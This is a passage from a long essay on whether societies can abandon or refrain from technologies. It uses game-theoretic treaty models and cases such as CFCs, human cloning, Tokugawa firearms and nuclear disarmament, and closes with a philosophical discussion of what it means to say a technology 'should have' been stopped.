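A slow return would not require anyone to starve. If women had 1.4 children each on average, each generation would be about two-thirds the size of the last, and the population would fall from 8.3 billion to 130 million in about ten generations, or three centuries. Wild plants and animals would also need to recover on the abandoned land. No government could bind people to such a plan for three centuries, and those born halfway through might well prefer to keep farming. A new way of producing as much food could end the dependence on fertilizer or ploughed fields much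 sooner, but people would then depend on the replacement. So even someone convinced that farming was a mistake has good reason not to abolish it now.

### Rivals who would exploit a withdrawal

Dafoe's theory of military and economic competition, described earlier, explains why societies adopt a technology they would rather avoid. The same competition can prevent them from giving it up. Suppose two kingdoms, North and South, both have the steel furnace that strips their forests. The table shows how well each kingdom does, with North's result first.

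| | South gives up the furnace | South keeps the furnace |
|---|---|---|
| **North gives up the furnace** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North keeps the furnace** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If South gives up its furnace, North gets 4 by keeping its own and 3 by giving it up. If South keeps its furnace, North gets 2 by keeping its own and 1 by giving it up. North therefore does better with a furnace whatever South does, and the same is true for South. So they both keep their furnaces and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if they both gave them up.

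Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, because neither kingdom can gain by changing course alone. It is also Pareto-inefficient, because another outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for neither. Shalizi's *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* applies the same terms to people who keep an old technology because switching alone would leave each of them worse off.

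But the truck owners, unlike the kingdoms, would stick to a joint change without being forced. They would need help to switch to steam, but if everyone on the island did so on the same day, each farmer would then want steam because the others had it. If the kingdoms closed their furnaces on the same day, each would be tempted to rebuild in secret, because a lone furnace raises its owner's result from 3 to 4.

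A treaty could remove the temptation by imposing a penalty greater than 1 on any kingdom with a furnace. Each kingdom would then do better without a furnace, whatever the other did. If inspectors found only half the hidden furnaces, the penalty would have to be greater than 2.

The kingdoms might manage to do without furnaces, even with no penalty, if they deal with each other year after year. Each could promise to do without a furnace until the other cheats, and then to keep one permanently. A kingdom that cheats gains 1 this year but loses 1 in every later year, when it gets 2 instead of 3. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, the promise is worth keeping as long as *d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 1, or *d* is at least a half. That doesn't require much patience from a government. However, the calculation assumes that the other kingdom survives to retaliate. The threat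 won't deter a kingdom that could conquer its neighbour during a year with the only furnace.

The numbers also depend on the assumption that both kingdoms would be better off without furnaces. Rulers who say they keep a weapon or a machine only because of competition may be right, or they may just like having it. One test is whether they would give it up if an effective treaty made everyone else give it up too.

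### Skills, institutions and livelihoods

Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electric power networks, used the term "technological momentum" for the way large systems become harder to redirect as they mature. He offered it as a middle position between technological determinism and the view that society shapes its technology. People outside a young system can influence its design fairly easily. Once the system includes specialised equipment, large organisations and thousands of trained staff, society adapts more to the system. If Hughes is right, determinism becomes more accurate as a technology gets older.

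When a country replaces its draught horses with tractors, harness makers and ploughmen retire without training apprentices, and breeders go out of business. To reverse the change, farmers would first need enough horses, which would be slow to breed because a mare has at most one foal a year. New ploughmen could learn only part of the skill from old manuals. Meanwhile, mechanics, fuel suppliers and dealers depend on tractors for their income, and colleges teach new farmers to drive them.

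Unruh argues in *Understanding Carbon lock-in* that technologies and the institutions around them reinforce each other. Organisations that build infrastructure then have reason to protect it, and this can keep out even clearly better alternatives for a long time.

The people who depend on a technology can block its removal even when most others would gain. Say that abolishing one would save ten million people £20 a year each but cost 20,000 workers £5,000 a year each. The total gain is £200 million and the total loss £100 million, so the country would benefit overall. But each worker has 250 times as much at stake as each person who would save money, and is far more likely to organise, lobby and vote on the issue. The government could tax some of the gain to compensate the workers in full, which might end their opposition if they believed the payments would continue.

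British railways used small coal wagons until the government nationalised the railways and the mines after the Second World War, although the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking the wagons as absurdly small in 1915. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that replacing them and their associated infrastructure with larger, modern equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But many of the wagons belonged to collieries, and nineteenth-century regulations required the railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Van Vleck defended the wagons as a convenient way to deliver small loads, but Scott found that few customers benefited from this.

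It is hard to know how often institutions hold a technology in place for this long. Koretsky and Stegmaier observe in *Technologies in Decline* that scholars have mostly studied how new technologies emerge and have only recently begun to study how old ones decline. That emphasis may make established technologies look more secure than they are.

### What agreement could not undo

If everyone involved agreed to give up a technology and kept their word, some obstacles would disappear and others would be easier to manage. North and South could close their furnaces, because they keep them running only out of fear of each other. The farmers could all stop spraying in the same season. Typists would still have to practise for a hundred hours and railways would still have to buy new wagons, but they could share the expense and plan for it. Most of what people call irreversible could be reversed this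 way. The British wagons show that such obstacles can last for decades, and that a change in ownership and law can end them.

No treaty or subsidy can make wild land feed 8.3 billion people, so while those people are alive they need farms or something equally productive. Some losses last even longer. If the villagers in the valley hunted the last of its wild cattle to extinction, their descendants could not go back to hunting them, however few people were left to feed.

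## Has any society stopped or given up a technology?

Some societies declined to develop or use a technology within their reach, some abandoned one they already relied on, and some may have lost a skill that nobody chose to give up. Restraint is a decision, so an accidental loss doesn't count as restraint, but it is relevant to whether people always keep knowledge once they have it.

### Technologies that people left alone

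The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of technological restraint, and his *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes several that involve weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, known as "death dust". Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

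Other possible examples involve no decision to hold back. People wove cloth for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Nuclear-powered aircraft were risky, but they were also expensive, and cancelling a project to save money doesn't show that a government would cancel a profitable one.

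Human reproductive cloning is a clearer case of restraint. In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration against it, though it is not binding, and the United States has never passed a federal ban. Researchers in Shanghai reported cloned monkeys in 2018, so there is probably no deep biological barrier to cloning humans. Yet nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned child exists.

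Societies have given up very little by not cloning people. Dolly was the only lamb to come from 277 attempts, so trying the same with people would have meant many failed pregnancies and probably some sick children. Most infertile couples have other ways to become parents. Barnett and colleagues also reasonably argue that the benefits would take decades to arrive, since a state that cloned its best scientists would have to wait for the clones to grow up. The prohibition covers only one use of the technique. Breeders still clone horses and cattle, and some laboratories have cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells.

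### Giving up what people already use

Refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foams once relied on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Two years later, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. It originally required industrialised countries to halve production of the main CFCs, and later amendments required a full phase-out. Every member of the UN has joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

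Several things made CFCs easier to give up than most technologies. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could also make the replacements, so a ban threatened one of their products but not their whole business. The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in CFCs with them. Richer members also paid for poorer ones to convert their factories.

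Cheating could also be detected, because CFCs end up in air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

People gave up CFCs but kept refrigeration by switching to other chemicals. Some of these replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. Scientists expect the layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition only in the 2060s.

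National exits from nuclear power follow a similar pattern. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactors closed in 1990. Germany depended more on nuclear power, which supplied over a fifth of its electricity in 2010. It shut eight of its seventeen reactors soon after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. Both countries could get electricity from other kinds of power station and from their neighbours. Italy has long imported power from France, much of it nuclear.

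These exits from nuclear power may not last. Italy's government approved a draft law in 2025 to allow reactors again, and Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law the same year. Later governments can reverse a decision to give up a technology unless returning to it has become difficult as well as unpopular. Countries can usually return to nuclear power because others still train engineers and sell reactors.

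### Did Japan give up the gun?

The usual example of a society that gave up a decisive weapon is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making huge numbers of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese then largely gave up guns and returned to the sword. The shoguns put gunsmiths under central control and licensed their sales, and orders dwindled. Perrin thought this was possible because the islands were easy to defend, the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman, and swords had great symbolic and aesthetic value.

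Later historians have found too many guns in Tokugawa Japan for this to be right. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes guns as ordinary farm equipment, which villagers used to drive boar and deer from their crops. Officials registered and licensed these guns but did not confiscate them all. Regional lords kept firearms in their armouries, and gunnery schools kept teaching. There was no general ban on firearms, although Maas lists a 250-year Tokugawa ban among his candidates.

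After the shogunate crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan went more than two centuries without a major war, so gunsmiths had little reason to improve on the old matchlocks. When American warships threatened the country in 1853, the Japanese quickly began buying and copying modern weapons. This fits Allan Dafoe's view that military competition forces societies to adopt useful weapons.

### Skills that nobody decided to abandon

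Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants, who used far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older deposits but not in deposits from roughly the last 3,500 years. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that the Tasmanians had lost difficult skills because too few people were left to learn them.

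In Henrich's model, *N* learners in each generation try to copy the most skilled person. Most of them do worse than that person. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, which is larger for harder skills. Results also vary by an amount β, so a few learners may surpass their teacher through luck or a useful mistake. On Henrich's assumptions about how results vary, the average difference between the best learner and the teacher is

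−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577).

If this is positive, the skill improves over the generations, and if it is negative, the skill decays. If β is 1, a skill with an α of 8 needs about 1,700 learners to survive, so 4,000 islanders would keep it and improve it. A skill with an α of 9 needs about 4,600, so the same islanders would slowly lose it. While the land bridge existed, they could have learned from many more people and might have kept both skills.

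Critics doubt this explanation. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the number of tools the Tasmanians had may reflect what their environment required rather than the size of their population. Some archaeologists have suggested that people stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for their effort. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence linking population size to complex technology is weak, and that hunter-gatherers mostly learn from their parents rather than from the best practitioner in the population. The model shows how a society could lose a skill without choosing to, but it is uncertain whether the Tasmanians lost theirs this way.

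### Could people forget how to make the bomb?

Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* argues that technologies disappear because people abandon them, not because people forget how to make them. It answers the common claim that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons by pointing out that nobody uninvented the penny-farthing either. That is a fair point, but cyclists had a better bicycle to ride and, unlike countries giving up nuclear weapons, had no reason to worry that others might secretly keep theirs.

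In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) denied that the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons would always be there. Physics textbooks would survive disarmament, but MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designers also rely on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pass on through practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. If designers died without training successors, the practical ability to make the weapons could be lost, and a later generation would have to partly reinvent them. Uninvention here means this loss of practical ability. In a later version of the argument, in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie suggests that it might take a break of about two generations in design and production.

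Their first evidence comes from the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists expected the design work to be easy once they had the nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The initial plan for the laboratory was for a few dozen scientists and assistants, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. However, this shows only that the original task was hard, and later designers would start out knowing much more.

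MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories about their work, excluding secret designs. The interviewees said that computer models left out important physics and that experienced people had to judge when to trust them. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook that made all this knowledge explicit, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

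These witnesses had an interest in the answer. Some were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the belief that computers could not replace experience helped their case. MacKenzie acknowledges this. He also acknowledges that American designers worked on highly refined weapons, which leave less room for error than basic ones. So he and Spinardi looked at other countries. If written knowledge were enough, a country that had it should find the task much easier than the Americans did.

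| Programme | Began | First explosion | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | about 10 |

None of these later programmes was faster than the original. The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy an American bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos. But Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that both countries had to develop many of the practical skills afresh, and that Britain's bomb ended up significantly different from the one it was copying.

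The dates alone are weak evidence, though. Every programme had to produce all or nearly all of its own nuclear material, which usually took far more people and money than designing the bomb. The Americans had also spent wartime sums that few other countries could match. A slow programme may therefore have lacked factories rather than skill. All these countries' first tests also seem to have worked, and MacKenzie accepts that this is evidence against a strong version of his view.

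A case from inside the United States avoids some of these problems. In 1952 the country opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, and gave its cleared staff access to the written records of Los Alamos. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one left the test tower standing. Its first success came in 1955. But its designers had deliberately tried something new, so their failures don't show what would have happened if they had followed the records.

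In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, the historian of science Michael Aaron Dennis reviews the same evidence and calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". He cites news reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and nuclear material, which seem to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme. But he points out that tacit knowledge can be built into equipment. Copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction once took a technician with "golden hands", and now laboratories buy a machine that does it. If the same happened to the skills behind nuclear weapons, losing the people who have them would matter less.

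### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that the laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about weapons design, and allowed them to use only unclassified sources. To test an idea, they described the test in writing, and anonymous weapons designers sent back a calculated result. After three years of part-time work, the physicists submitted a design. A Livermore designer told them it would have worked, with a force of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

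This is a serious problem for the view that designers can learn their craft only from other designers. But the team never built anything, so we can learn little from the result about the skills needed for manufacturing. The anonymous experts also gave the team feedback that a country starting alone would have to get from its own experiments. And the three physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, as everyone would in a world that had disarmed. Nautilus concludes that the real obstacle is nuclear material, not knowledge.

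MacKenzie and Spinardi concede much of this and give three reasons not to exaggerate uninvention: people would know that the task was feasible, they could draw on related skills from civilian nuclear power and other industries, and a crude weapon might require less skill than the sophisticated ones governments have pursued. Nobody is known to have tried that last route, and experts disagree about whether it would work. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore expect lost skill to slow rearmament, and think disarmament would also depend on controlling nuclear material and persuading states that they are safer without the weapons.

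Even if lost knowledge only delays rearmament, the delay could do much to deter it when inspectors are looking for violations. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of detecting a secret programme. A state that can rebuild its weapons in one year then has a 70% chance of finishing undetected. If it has to recover lost skills and facilities, and rebuilding takes five years in total, its chance falls to 17%. If rebuilding takes ten years, its chance falls to about 3%.

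### The cost of remembering

The United States saw how quickly expertise in nuclear weapons can fade when it voluntarily paused testing for three years, starting in 1958. People who worked through the pause told MacKenzie that their colleagues came to trust the computer models more as senior staff left. When testing resumed, they discovered that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons.

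A longer break began in 1992, when the United States halted its explosive tests. President Clinton required the government to be able to resume within two to three years. Officials kept staff at the test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired specialists. Ritchie (2023) writes in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that these preparations fell short. A 2021 report from Johns Hopkins University found that the test teams had dispersed long ago and that most of their equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a former Los Alamos official quoted in the report, said the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

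The government fared better with the weapons themselves, but only by spending heavily on new laboratories, computer simulations and training. Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and his co-author Christopher Henke, whose 2012 study Ritchie discusses, call this "sociotechnical repair". On their account, weapons knowledge can decay even while its holders are alive, so people have to keep repairing it by replacing old equipment, reorganising institutions and finding new reasons to value the work. This revises MacKenzie and Spinardi's account in two ways. First, designers can preserve much of their expertise without explosive tests by changing how they learn, so a test ban need not cause uninvention. Second, a government that stops paying for the repairs could lose the expertise even if it never decides to disarm.

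Knowledge of how to build a bomb is therefore not permanent. A state has to work continually to keep a bomb programme alive, and may lose it through neglect alone. But the world would lose the technology only if every state that had it let its skills lapse.

### What would make disarmament last

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six by the end of the 1980s. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* notes that its government dismantled them in the early 1990s. The government did not tell the public until 1993. By then Cuban troops had left Angola, the Cold War was over and apartheid was ending. The weapons had lost most of their purpose and become an obstacle to better relations with other countries. The white government may also not have wanted to leave them to its successors.

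It is less clear how permanently South Africa has given up nuclear weapons. According to *Staying the Course* (Pretorius 2024), its policymakers think of irreversibility rather narrowly, as putting the nuclear material to non-military use under international safeguards. The country still has its highly enriched uranium, and Pretorius expects it to give this up only as part of a wider effort that includes the nuclear-armed states. Since the material is usually the hardest part of a weapon to obtain, South Africa would have a head start if it decided to build weapons again, though inspectors would probably notice.

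Ritchie treats the irreversibility of disarmament as a matter of degree. A state that takes its warheads apart but stores the components has made only a small commitment. Closing its production plants as well is a larger one, and giving up civilian reactors and fuel plants would go further. Reversing disarmament requires both the capacity to rearm and the intention to do so. A country with a large nuclear industry may therefore stay disarmed because its people now find the weapons shameful, while a country that still wants them may stay disarmed because it lacks the means to build them.

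On this account, a nuclear weapons programme combines materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. If a state separates these but leaves each one intact, it can reassemble them. Reassembly becomes very hard once the skilled people have gone, the plants no longer exist and nobody can make a career in the field. Ritchie finds that such a decline began in the United States during the 1990s. Ambitious officers lost interest in nuclear postings, experts left and environmental problems closed factories. When one plant closed, officials estimated that moving its work elsewhere would take at least twelve years. The government then intervened to stop the decline because it wanted to keep its weapons.

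New institutions can also make a return harder. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to dismantle launchers and secure nuclear material, and funded civilian projects for former weapons scientists. It also bought uranium from Russian warheads after Russia had diluted it into reactor fuel. Power stations then used the fuel, so the uranium could not go back into weapons.

No such measure can guarantee permanent disarmament. Ritchie accepts that a state willing to spend whatever time and money it took could probably rearm. But a permanent guarantee is a demanding standard. If a transition counts as irreversible when no one able to reverse it would accept the expense and difficulty of doing so, then disarmament can also be irreversible, as long as rearming is slow, expensive and likely to provoke a response before it succeeds.

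### What the successes have in common

Four conditions recur in the clearest cases. People had a substitute for what they gave up, only a few producers had to stop, others could see whether they had stopped, and anyone who cheated would have gained an advantage only slowly.

| Case | Substitute | Number who had to stop | Could others see cheating? | Advantage to a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Other ways to have children | Many capable laboratories | Not reliably | Decades away |
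| CFCs | Other coolants and propellants | A few large companies | Yes, in the air | Modest savings |
| German nuclear power | Other power stations and imports | A few operators under one government | Yes | Little |
| South Africa's bombs | A safer region and better foreign relations | One government | Partly, through inspections | Small once the threat had faded |

Cloning shows that not every condition is necessary. Many laboratories might be capable of a secret attempt, and it would be hard to detect, but few people have a strong reason to try. Maas identifies other helpful features, including a long development process that brings no profit before it is finished, a single institution in control, and public aversion.

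Countries can secretly break a ban on a technology when nobody can detect the cheating, as happened with biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, though it gave up less than it might seem, since it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Most major powers signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after joining.

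No society in these cases clearly gave up a decisive advantage that nothing else could provide. The nuclear cases come closest. The states that considered or began nuclear programmes and then stopped gave up something very powerful, but many were allies of the United States and could rely on American weapons for protection. South Africa faced no nuclear-armed enemy that would have gained from its disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union, which each faced a nuclear-armed enemy, made large cuts to their arsenals but never gave them up.

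So the record doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues' claim that people cannot prevent a technology with a unique and overwhelming advantage, but it doesn't give the claim much support either, because there have been so few such technologies. Even if each attempt to stop one had a 45% chance of success, five independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Five failures therefore cannot show that success is impossible, or even very unlikely.

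### Cases missing from the record

Counting more cases would help only if the count were unbiased. Maas thinks that historians probably underestimate restraint, because weapons that were never built get less attention than those that were. Some abandoned projects are still secret, and others left no documents. When a government declines to pursue a weapon, people may also assume afterwards that it could never have worked, and so not count the decision as restraint.

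Other biases make restraint look more common than it is. People looking for examples may mistakenly count projects that failed because of cost or poor engineering. Some restraint is only temporary, and a list compiled today cannot show which technologies people will build later. Successful cheating also goes undetected. In 1985 the ban on biological weapons would have looked like one of the great successes of arms control, because few outsiders knew how large the Soviet programme had become.

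The evidence could also be distorted in the opposite way if competition is as harsh as Dafoe suggests. A kingdom that refused a new weapon and lost the next war might appear in the records only as a conquered province, with no sign that it had refused anything. Any list of societies that showed restraint would then omit both the refusal and the defeat it led to.

We therefore cannot tell from a list of 160 candidates how often restraint succeeds, even if every entry is genuine, because we would also need to know how many times people seriously tried to stop a technology and failed. The list is more useful for finding out what the people who stopped were able to do, and whether anyone else was in a position to do the same.

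## What would make "we should have stopped it" true?

The simplest objection to this judgement is that nobody can change the past. Farming spread thousands of years ago, and nobody can prevent that now. If "should" applies only to what people can do, it may seem pointless to say that people should have stopped farming.

But "should have" concerns what people could do at the time. Someone who says that a driver should have braked before a bend means that he was able to brake as he approached it and had good reason to, even though he can't go back and do it. In the earlier example of the steam engine, people in year 50 can truly say that the government should have banned the engine in year 10, if a ban was a good idea then. If such claims were true only while the decision could still be changed, no past decision could count as a mistake. The judgement is also useful, because the same government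 may soon have to decide about another engine.

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman defines an option as something an agent can do, where "can" implies some form of personal control. What an agent controls may depend on earlier preparation. Suppose the government could enforce a ban on the engine in year 10 only if it had begun training inspectors in year 8, but it didn't train them. By year 10 a ban was no longer an option. But in year 8 the government could have trained the inspectors and later banned the engine, so perhaps it should have done both. A critic who says the government could have imposed the ban in year 10 would be wrong about that year, but could still be right that it missed a chance.

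### Two senses of "should"

Around 1930, American chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants. CFCs replaced gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride, which were poisonous and sometimes killed people when a refrigerator leaked. Scientists did not warn that CFCs could damage the ozone layer until 1974. If the chemists had known all the facts, they would have had good reason to look for a different gas, but on the evidence they had, CFCs were a clear improvement.

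*Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that the philosopher Derek Parfit thought people need several senses of "wrong" to describe such cases. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. To find out whether it is wrong in the evidence-relative sense, we instead suppose that the beliefs the available evidence clearly supports are true, and ask whether the act would then be wrong for someone who held them. "Should" and "ought" have the same two senses. Given the facts, the chemists perhaps ought not to have introduced CFCs, but given the evidence available, they did nothing wrong.

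Frank Jackson published the best-known case of this kind in 1991. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She knows that drug B would partially cure him and that he would stay ill permanently without treatment. She also knows that either A or C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. In fact, A is the cure. Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011) sets out Zimmerman's version, which assigns a value to each outcome.

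| Option | What might happen, on the doctor's evidence | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

The expected value is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. For drug A it is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. The doctor therefore ought to give drug A on the facts and drug B on the evidence. The case is unusual because she knows beforehand that B isn't the best drug. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) describes a similar choice with more lives at stake. Ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and rescuers have enough sandbags to protect one shaft from a flood. Protecting the wrong shaft would drown all ten,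 while protecting neither would drown one. The rescuers ought to protect neither, although they know that protecting the right shaft would be better.

Governments can face the same kind of choice. Suppose a new technology is worth 10 if it is safe and −200 if it isn't, with a 10% chance that it isn't. A ban is worth 0 either way. A small trial is worth 4 if the technology is safe and −6 if it isn't, so its expected value is 3, compared with −11 for a full release. The trial is therefore the best option. But if the technology turns out to be safe, critics can say the government should have released it to everyone, and if it turns out to be dangerous, they can say it should have been banned. In either case they will be right about which option would have had the best result, but the trial will still have been the right decision given the evidence the government had.

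Zimmerman thinks the evidence-relative "ought" is the one that matters to a conscientious person. He argues that such a person never deliberately does what she believes is wrong. A conscientious doctor gives drug B, so giving it can't be wrong. But it would be wrong if "ought" depended on the facts. Smith replies that Zimmerman does let conscientious people *risk* doing wrong. A doctor who was 99.998% sure that right and wrong depend on the facts would still give drug B, and it is hard to see why removing the last 0.002% of doubt should make such a difference.

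Even if the evidence is what matters, people may disagree about which evidence counts. Zimmerman now counts only beliefs that an agent has formed and has good grounds for, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*. On that view, a minister who leaves a report on the dangers of a new engine unopened might do nothing wrong by approving the engine. Zimmerman can say that the minister should have read the report. But the reviewer objects that people usually investigate to find out what they *already* ought to do, not to change what that is. That seems right for governments, which have the staff and time to investigate, so a judgement about what they should have done ought to include the evidence that a reasonable enquiry would have given them.

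### When a bad decision turns out well

Suppose stopping a technology is worth 0, and going ahead has a 90% chance of being worth 10 and a 10% chance of being worth −200. The expected value of going ahead is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11. On the evidence, people should have stopped it, even if they went ahead and it turned out well. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected value is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−200) = 7.9, so on the evidence they were right to go ahead, even if disaster followed.

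| Chance of disaster, on the evidence | What happened | Right choice on the evidence | Best choice on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All went well | Stop | Go ahead |
| 10% | Disaster | Stop | Stop |
| 1% | All went well | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 1% | Disaster | Go ahead | Stop |

Going ahead and stopping are equally good when the chance of disaster is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. So if one person thinks the risk looked like 3% and another thinks it looked like 6%, they can disagree about whether someone should have stopped the technology, even if they agree about everything that happened and how good or bad it was.

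For a new technology, nobody may be able to estimate the risk. Smith describes a doctor in this position, who can leave a patient's tremor untreated or prescribe one of two treatments. He knows the possible results but not their probabilities. A reliable colleague tells him that leaving the tremor untreated does not have the highest expected value. But the worst result of leaving it untreated is worth −30, while the worst results of the treatments are worth −110 and −160. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor could reasonably leave it untreated.

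She uses the case to show that Zimmerman's argument would also count against his own view, not to conclude that people should always avoid the worst possible result. But the case suggests that expected value may not settle what people should do when they have almost no idea of the probabilities. Someone could then defend a ban on a poorly understood technology if the ban's worst case is milder than that of going ahead. A ban on a medical technology might not meet this condition if it could leave a deadly disease without a cure.

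### What would have happened instead

Whether people should have stopped a technology depends partly on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis explained such claims in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but not C.

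The answer depends on what makes a world close. If closeness meant overall resemblance, the closest world in which a government banned the steam engine would probably be one where somebody else soon built it, because that world would look most like ours. Nearly every technology would then seem inevitable, whatever the historical evidence. Kit Fine raised this sort of problem in 1975. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war, yet a world in which the button failed would be more like ours. Lewis answered in 1979 that the closest worlds avoid large breaches of the laws of nature and match the actual world exactly for as long as possible, while approximate resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. So to judge what a ban would have done, we should imagine history running as it did until shortly before the decision, change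 something small, such as two legislators' votes, and work out what would have followed.

Leaded petrol shows how much "if someone had stopped it" leaves out. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that prevents engine knock. The US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925 and appointed a committee, which examined drivers and garage workers. It found no clear cases of lead poisoning and no good grounds for a ban, but recommended further study. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

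Several different people or governments could have stopped leaded petrol, with different results. New York City banned it for a few years in the 1920s, but a federal ban would have affected the whole country and perhaps discouraged other countries from starting to use it. The results would also have depended on how long the ban lasted. A federal ban in 1926 might have spared millions of children from breathing lead, but far fewer if Congress had repealed it in 1929. On Lewis's theory, "If the government had banned it, *C* would have happened" can be true while "if the government had banned it and then given in, *C* would have happened" is false, because the closest worlds with a temporary ban may be quite different from the closest worlds with a ban.

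We also need to know what people would have used instead. Engineers already knew that alcohol prevented knocking, although it took much more alcohol than lead. Drivers would probably have paid more for fuel but kept their cars. Other technologies had worse replacements. A country that cancelled its nuclear power stations in the 1970s might well have burned more coal, which kills far more people for each unit of electricity.

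In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to work out in detail what the United States of 1890 would have used in place of railways. He imagined wagons and some 5,000 miles of extra canals, and estimated that the added cost of moving farm goods would have been less than 3% of national output. He also suggested that without railways people might have developed motor vehicles sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that this was inconsistent, because a society with the technical knowledge to build cars early would probably have built railways too.

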